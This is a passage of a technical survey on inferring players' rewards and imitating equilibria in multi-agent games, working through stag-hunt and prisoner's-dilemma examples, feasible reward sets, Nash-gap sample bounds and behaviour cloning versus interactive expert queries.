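If all demonstrators pursue the same reward under the same conditions, they also share the same multiplier λ, and an analyst who only wants to imitate them can infer r − λc as a single reward. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* notes that, for some classes of constraints, learning from one task reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. According to Liu and colleagues, this simplification makes training more stable but the constraint harder to apply elsewhere.

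Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, consider players who maximise the sum of their rewards under common hard constraints. Their method learns weights for each player's reward and for the constraints from recordings that several learners hold separately and do not share. Because the team maximises one combined reward, each constraint has a single weight for all players, and the problem of the two drivers does not arise.

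When rewards differ, a large enough penalty can still enforce a hard constraint. If the two drivers' limit were 0, any penalty above 3 would keep both at 0, but a new driver who values speed at 5 could need a larger one. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) learns such a penalty for use in other tasks. It splits an inferred total reward into a task reward, which must come from a known set of possible rewards, and a remainder that represents the constraint. The remainder transfers only if it is large enough for the new task.

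Liu and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. A short route through a certain state earns 10, and a detour earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the detour, so we could infer a penalty of 1.1 for that state, which reduces the short route's value to 8.9. If the detour later earns only 8.8, an agent with this penalty takes the short route, while an agent that has learned to treat the state as forbidden still takes the detour.

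## 2021 to 2026: What play in a game reveals about each player's reward

When demonstrators act separately and we know how they choose, their behaviour determines each one's total reward up to potential shaping. Behaviour in a game determines much less, because a player's reward depends on what everyone does, and a recording mostly shows what happens when everyone behaves as usual. The game methods of the 2010s each selected one reward that fits the recorded behaviour. Later work studies the full set of rewards that fit and how much data is needed to find it.

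### What one equilibrium leaves open

According to Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that a single Nash equilibrium is a poor basis for inferring rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi extend this point to the whole feasible reward set. Suppose the players follow a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. A reward r_i is feasible for player i if some value function V_i satisfies three conditions in every state:

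- When everyone follows the equilibrium, r_i(s,a) equals V_i(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_i(s′).
- When only player i deviates, r_i(s,a) is at most V_i(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_i(s′).
- When anyone else deviates, r_i(s,a) can be anything.

(The general formula that Freihaut and Ramponi print also fixes the rewards when others deviate. This seems to be a slip, since their own example leaves those rewards free.)

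With a single demonstrator, the observed policy restricts the reward of every action, because no other player can deviate. With two players and five actions each, a player has 25 rewards in each state, one for each pair of actions, and the equilibrium restricts only the 5 where the other player does not deviate. With ten players, it restricts 5 of almost ten million.

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag is worth more, but catching one takes both hunters. If we observe that both always hunt stag, we learn only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The table shows one hunter's payoffs in the true game and in two other games that fit the observation equally well. The other hunter's payoffs are symmetric.

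| | True game | Game X | Game Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Only this hunter hunts stag | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Only this hunter hunts hare | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Pure Nash equilibria | Both stag, or both hare | Both stag | Both stag, or exactly one hunts hare |

In the true game, each hunter wants to do what the other does. In game X, each does better to hunt stag, whatever the other does. In game Y, the worst outcome is for both to hunt hare, much as the worst outcome on the one-lane bridge is for both drivers to go.

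Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a reward is feasible only if every equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under that reward. This excludes games X and Y, because neither has an equilibrium in which both players hunt hare. The definition still allows a reward that is zero everywhere. Applying it would also require the analyst to know all the equilibria of the true game, and they acknowledge that computing even one is intractable in general.

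### The Nash gap

With one demonstrator, we can judge an inferred reward by training a policy on it and measuring how much true return that policy loses. In a game, two equilibria can be worth different amounts to the same player, so a difference in return doesn't necessarily indicate an error. Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash gap instead, the most that any player could gain by changing policy alone:

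gap(π) = max over i and π_i′ of [ V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π) ]

where V_i is player i's true expected return. The gap is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium of the true game.

Suppose we train two new hunters on game Y, and one learns to hunt stag and the other hare. In the true game, both get 0. The hare hunter could get 3 by switching to stag, so the gap is 3. If both new hunters hunt hare, the gap is zero, although each gets 1 where the demonstrators got 3. A small gap therefore means that the players have little reason to deviate, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

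To bound the amount of data, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that the analyst can query a simulator for the next state after any joint action in any state. With n states, N players, k actions each and rewards of at most R in size, the number of samples that guarantees a gap of at most ε is of the order of

γ² R² n k^N / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² ),

ignoring logarithms. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, and each additional player multiplies the number by k. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000.

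### What randomness adds

In a logit equilibrium, the frequencies of the actions carry information about how much better one is than another. For player i, the observed policies give

Σ π_−i(a_−i|s) r_i(s,a) = τ log π_i(a_i|s) + V_i(s) − γ Σ π_−i(a_−i|s) P(s′|s,a) V_i(s′)

where the sums run over the others' actions and the next states. This is the single-demonstrator formula, except that an average over the others' actions has replaced the reward. The identifiability results of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues therefore apply to the average, not to the reward itself.

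Freihaut and Ramponi return to the stag hunt with one careless hunter, at temperature 2, and one careful hunter, at temperature 1. The careless one hunts stag 78% of the time and the careful one 89%. Write x for the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and y for the gain when the other hunts hare. The two policies give

0.89x + 0.11y = 2.58 (careless hunter)

0.78x + 0.22y = 2.14 (careful hunter).

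If we assume that the game is symmetric, then both hunters have the same x and y, and the solution is close to the true values, x = 3 and y = −1. Neither game X (x = 2, y = 1) nor game Y (x = 0, y = 9) fits.

The inference depends heavily on the assumption of symmetry. Without it, each hunter has their own x and y but still supplies only one equation. If we multiply the payoffs of game X by 1.36 for the careless hunter and by 1.20 for the careful one, both equations hold and stag is again always the better choice. The different temperatures matter too, because if the hunters were equally careful and hunted stag equally often, their two equations would be the same.

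This kind of randomness leaves a zero-sum game with only one equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi also argue that it does so for games in general, but the stag hunt is a counterexample. At temperature 0.2, it has three logit equilibria in which both hunters behave alike, and they hunt stag 0.8%, 17% or almost 100% of the time.

Getting the extra information also requires more data. For two logit players, the sample bound has an additional factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability is 5%, the factor is 160,000.

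### Why a common interest is hard to see

Even a complete record of how each player responds to every action of the other leaves something out. Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and compare it with an altered game:

| One player's payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| This player defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 5 |
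| This player cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 4 |

In both games, a player who defects instead of cooperating gains 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The altered game adds 3 to a player's payoff whenever the other player defects. Since the players act at the same time, neither can change the other's action, so the addition doesn't affect their choices. In a single round, adding any function of the other players' actions to a player's payoff has no effect on choices either. Nash, correlated and logit equilibria all depend only on what a player gains by switching actions, as does the equilibrium used in MA-AIRL.

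The two games nevertheless call for opposite advice. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if someone could make them cooperate. In the altered game, both already do better than they would by cooperating. For separate demonstrators, the problem was how to split known total rewards into r_0 and b_i. Here the players' choices do not determine even the total rewards, and they do not show whether the players want the same thing from each other.

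Repeating the game can help distinguish the two reward functions. If the game continues with a discount factor of 0.9, and player 2 starts by cooperating and then copies player 1's previous action, player 1 gets a total of 30 in the prisoner's dilemma by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. In the altered game, the totals are 30 and 41. Because player 1's action now affects what player 2 does in the next round, an optimal player 1 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and defects in the altered game. If we see player 1 cooperate, and we know both players expect this pattern, we can infer that player 1 values player 2's cooperation.

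### Common and opposed parts

Any two-player game splits into a common part and an opposed part:

c = (r_1 + r_2)/2 and d = (r_1 − r_2)/2, so that r_1 = c + d and r_2 = c − d.

If we take the shared reward to be the average of the two total rewards, then r_0 = c, b_1 = d and b_2 = −d. Here are both parts for the two games above:

| Outcome | Dilemma, common | Dilemma, opposed | Altered, common | Altered, opposed |
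|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Only player 1 defects | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Only player 2 defects | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mutual cooperation gives the common part its highest value in the dilemma and its lowest in the altered game. But in both games, the sum of the common part's values when the players act alike, minus the sum when they act differently, is −1. This number measures how the effect of one player's action depends on the other's, and adding a function of a single player's action to the common part cannot change it. For Carla and Dan on the one-lane bridge, the same calculation gives −4, their shared penalty for meeting.

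In 2011, Candogan and colleagues published a different decomposition, which separates the parts of the payoffs that affect choices from the part that doesn't. Any finite game is the sum of three parts. The nonstrategic part contains payoffs that depend only on the other players' actions. In the potential part, a single function describes every player's incentives. The harmonic part contains cyclical conflicts such as matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the nonstrategic part is worth 4 to a player when the other cooperates and 0.5 when the other defects. In the altered game, these values are 4 and 3.5, and the other two parts are unchanged. The difference that makes the first game a dilemma is therefore entirely in the nonstrategic part, which one-shot choices cannot reveal.

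The remaining part of the prisoner's dilemma is a pure potential game, even though the players' interests conflict. Two teammates would make exactly the same choices as these players if each teammate received 0 when both cooperate, 2 when only one defects and 3 when both defect. This is because defecting would still gain a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, as it does in the dilemma. So aligned incentives are only weak evidence that players have aligned interests.

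Assuming in advance that the players' interests are purely common or purely opposed removes the hidden part, provided that we see how each player responds to every action of the other. If their interests are purely common, both players have the same reward, and we can determine it up to a constant by starting from mutual cooperation and adding up the observed gains to reach every other outcome. With k actions each, there are 2k(k − 1) observed gains and only k² − 1 unknown differences, so the extra gains can be used as a check. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gains pass this check and the method returns the teammates' reward, which is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 if one player defects and 3 if both do. This is the only common reward that fits, and it wrongly makes mutual defection the best outcome.

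The players' interests cannot be purely opposed, because that would give player 1 two different rewards for mutual defection. Let player 1's reward for mutual cooperation be 0. If player 2 defects first, player 2 gains 2, so player 1's reward falls to −2. Player 1 then gains 1 by defecting too, which makes the reward for mutual defection −1. If player 1 defects first, player 1's reward rises to 2, then falls to 1 when player 2 gains 1 by defecting too.

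We can see how a player responds to each of the other's actions when one moves after the other, or when their actions are correlated. If they choose simultaneously and independently, each player's policy reveals only how much that player gains from choosing one action over another, averaged over the other player's actions. Two players with k actions each then give us 2(k − 1) numbers. For k = 5, that is 8 numbers, but there are 24 unknown reward differences even if we assume that the players' interests are purely common or purely opposed. The analyst therefore has to restrict the rewards further.

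### Zero-sum players with a few features

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assume that two logit players have opposed interests, that their temperature is known, and that player 1's payoff is a weighted sum of d known features:

Q(a,b) = φ(a,b) · θ

Comparing a player's baseline action with each of that player's other actions gives one linear equation in θ. With m actions for one player and n for the other, there are m + n − 2 equations, and the policies determine θ if and only if the equations have rank d. To estimate θ, Liao and colleagues count how often each player chooses each action, insert these frequencies into the equations and solve them by least squares. The error in the estimated payoffs shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of recorded rounds.

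The rank depends on how the players behave as well as on the features. Suppose the only unknown in matching pennies is the stake. Both players choose heads half the time whatever the stake is, so every coefficient in the equations is zero and the recording contains no information about the stake. In such cases, Liao and colleagues keep all weights up to a chosen size that roughly satisfy the equations. They prove that this set approaches the true feasible set, again at a rate of 1/√M.

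The method extends to games with several steps by applying it to the Q-function at each step, estimating the transition probabilities, and then working out the reward. The guarantee on the reward at a given step requires the rank condition to hold at that step and every later one. It also requires every state to have at least some minimum probability of occurring at each step, because the method estimates the policies separately in each state. Under these conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of recorded episodes.

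The rank condition rules out potential shaping by assumption, because it can be met only with features that cannot represent shaping. The amount that shaping adds to Q in a state cancels out of all the equations, so features that could represent that amount would make the rank too low.

### When the temperature is unknown

Doubling both the payoffs and the temperature τ leaves a logit equilibrium unchanged, as it does for a single demonstrator. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate both the payoff weights θ and τ by assuming that the analyst knows the length of the vector θ. Their method first solves the equations for θ/τ by least squares, then chooses τ so that θ has the assumed length. They prove that this identifies θ and τ exactly when the equations have full rank and the players do not choose uniformly at random. The errors again shrink in proportion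 to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

They tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, five features, a true temperature of 2 and weights of length 1. After 10,000 recorded rounds, the average errors in the weights were:

| How the analyst treats the temperature | Error |
|---|---|
| Estimates it from the known length of the weights | 0.124 |
| Assumes 2, which is correct | 0.140 |
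| Assumes 1 | 0.503 |
| Assumes 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true temperature makes the weights half as long, which is an error of 0.5, and assuming twice the temperature doubles them, which is an error of 1. The relative importance of the features comes out right in every case. When Virk and colleagues gave the method the wrong length for the weights, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the direction of the weights was still accurate. So the method needs to be given the size of the rewards before it can estimate the temperature, which reflects how careful the players are, from their play.

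Virk and colleagues assume that both players have the same temperature, but the equations could in principle also show which of two opponents is more careful. Player 1's equations contain θ/τ_1 and player 2's contain θ/τ_2. The θ is the same in both only because we have assumed that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. We could not make this comparison for Eva and Finn, who acted separately.

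### Learning the whole set, or one member of it

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study how many rounds it takes to learn the set of all payoffs that fit the observed play. They consider single-round games with two players, k actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, and make no assumption about features or logit choices. They count an estimated set as accurate if every member lies within ε of some member of the true set, and vice versa.

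For exact Nash play, no number of rounds is enough in general. Suppose one hunter always hunts stag. If the other never hunts hare, stag must be at least as good for her as hare. If she hunts hare once in a million rounds, she must value the two equally, because nobody ever chooses a worse action in an exact equilibrium. A recording of a thousand rounds will almost certainly look the same in both cases. But the payoffs consistent with the first case include 1 for stag and −1 for hare, which are at least one unit away from any payoffs consistent with the second.

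Barbara and colleagues offer two ways around this. If every action that a player uses has a probability of at least p, the number of rounds needed for a failure probability of δ is of the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)) + (k + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The first term accounts for the rounds needed to find out which actions the players use. For example, it takes about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular action with a probability of 1%. The second term accounts for the rounds needed to estimate how often the players use each action.

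The alternative is to assume only that no player could gain more than α by switching. A very rare action then hardly affects which payoffs fit, and the number of rounds needed is on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/(ε²α) when ε is small, so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires ten times as many rounds. For both assumptions, Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can need fewer rounds, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The method that achieves these rates returns all payoffs for which the observed frequencies are an equilibrium, or an α-equilibrium, and this set stays large even when the analyst learns it accurately.

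Some applications need only one reward that fits. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, write the players' payoffs u_i as functions of unknown parameters θ and solve

min over θ, max over y of Σ_i [ u_i(y_i, x_−i; θ) − u_i(x; θ) ]

where x is the observed play and y_i is a possible deviation by player i. The algorithm alternates between changing the deviations to increase the players' total gain and changing θ to reduce it. If the largest possible gain is zero, x is a Nash equilibrium under θ.

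Finding reward parameters θ that make the observed play an equilibrium takes polynomial time in single-round games with finitely many actions, provided each player's gain from deviating is a convex function of θ. Computing a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is generally hard. The algorithm must be able to calculate payoffs and their gradients for any θ. In games with many steps, it needs a differentiable simulator, and the bound on iterations grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 1,024.

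Goktas and colleagues do not try to find the true parameters, which they note is impossible unless each equilibrium corresponds to exactly one set of parameters. Suppose one parameter in the prisoner's dilemma is how much a player values the other's cooperation. Changing it never changes the gain from deviating, so the algorithm would leave it at its starting value. Good predictions may not require the true parameters, however. An extension of the method looks for parameters and an equilibrium that together reproduce the data. It predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method.

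### Copying an equilibrium without its rewards

Copying the players' policies avoids the difficult task of determining their rewards. Tang and colleagues showed in 2024 that copying can fail in a way that it does not with one demonstrator. Learners can earn exactly what the experts earned while an opponent, or one of the learners, still has good reason to deviate.

Suppose an attacker can go right, which is worth 0 to both sides, or left, where the defender must choose between two positions. The attacker loses 1 if the defender chooses correctly and takes 3 from the defender otherwise. Expert defenders know the correct position, so expert attackers always go right, and the recordings contain no examples of defending the left. A cloned defender who picks a position at random there loses 1 on average. Two clones who play each other still go right and get 0, as the experts did, but the Nash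 gap is 1 because the attacker could gain that much on average by going left. Inferring rewards would not automatically solve the problem, because the recordings contain no choices on the left to infer them from.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that, in zero-sum games with many steps, the Nash gap of behaviour cloning is at most proportional to C/√M, where M is the number of recorded trajectories. C depends on what happens when one player switches to the best response to the opponent's clone, but plays it against the expert opponent. It measures how much more often this can lead to a state than the experts' own play does. In the example, C is infinite because the best response to the cloned defender goes left. The researchers also prove that, for every method that learns only from recordings, there is a game in which the expected gap is at least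 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9, even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities.

They avoid this limit by letting the learner ask the experts what they would do in any state it reaches. Their algorithm MURMAIL repeats three steps:

1. For each learner, train an opponent whose only aim is to reach states where the learner and the expert choose differently.
2. Play the learner against this opponent and ask the expert for an action in a state that comes up.
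3. Move the learner's policy towards the expert's answer.

In the example, the opponent would go left and the expert would show the correct position. The guarantee requires a number of questions proportional to 1/ε⁸, or 1/ε⁴ for another of their algorithms, which uses an oracle that can supply the best response to any policy. When C is finite, cloning needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε². In simulations of a game built to be difficult, cloning failed when C was infinite, while MURMAIL steadily reduced the gap. When C was finite, cloning could be more efficient than MURMAIL.

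All these results treat every state as unrelated to the others. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, describe each state and action by d features and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. Their version of C measures how well the recordings cover the features that a deviating player would encounter, rather than the exact states. A defender who has never seen the left could then still defend it well if it resembles positions in the recordings. Cloning needs a number of trajectories proportional to C²d/ε², while the amount of data their interactive algorithm needs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. A neural-network version of the interactive algorithm clearly outperformed cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

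Richer features can describe more games, but they make it more likely that a deviation leads to something the recordings do not cover. If every state and action had the same features, the recordings would cover every deviation, but such features can describe a game only if the next state has the same distribution whatever the players do.
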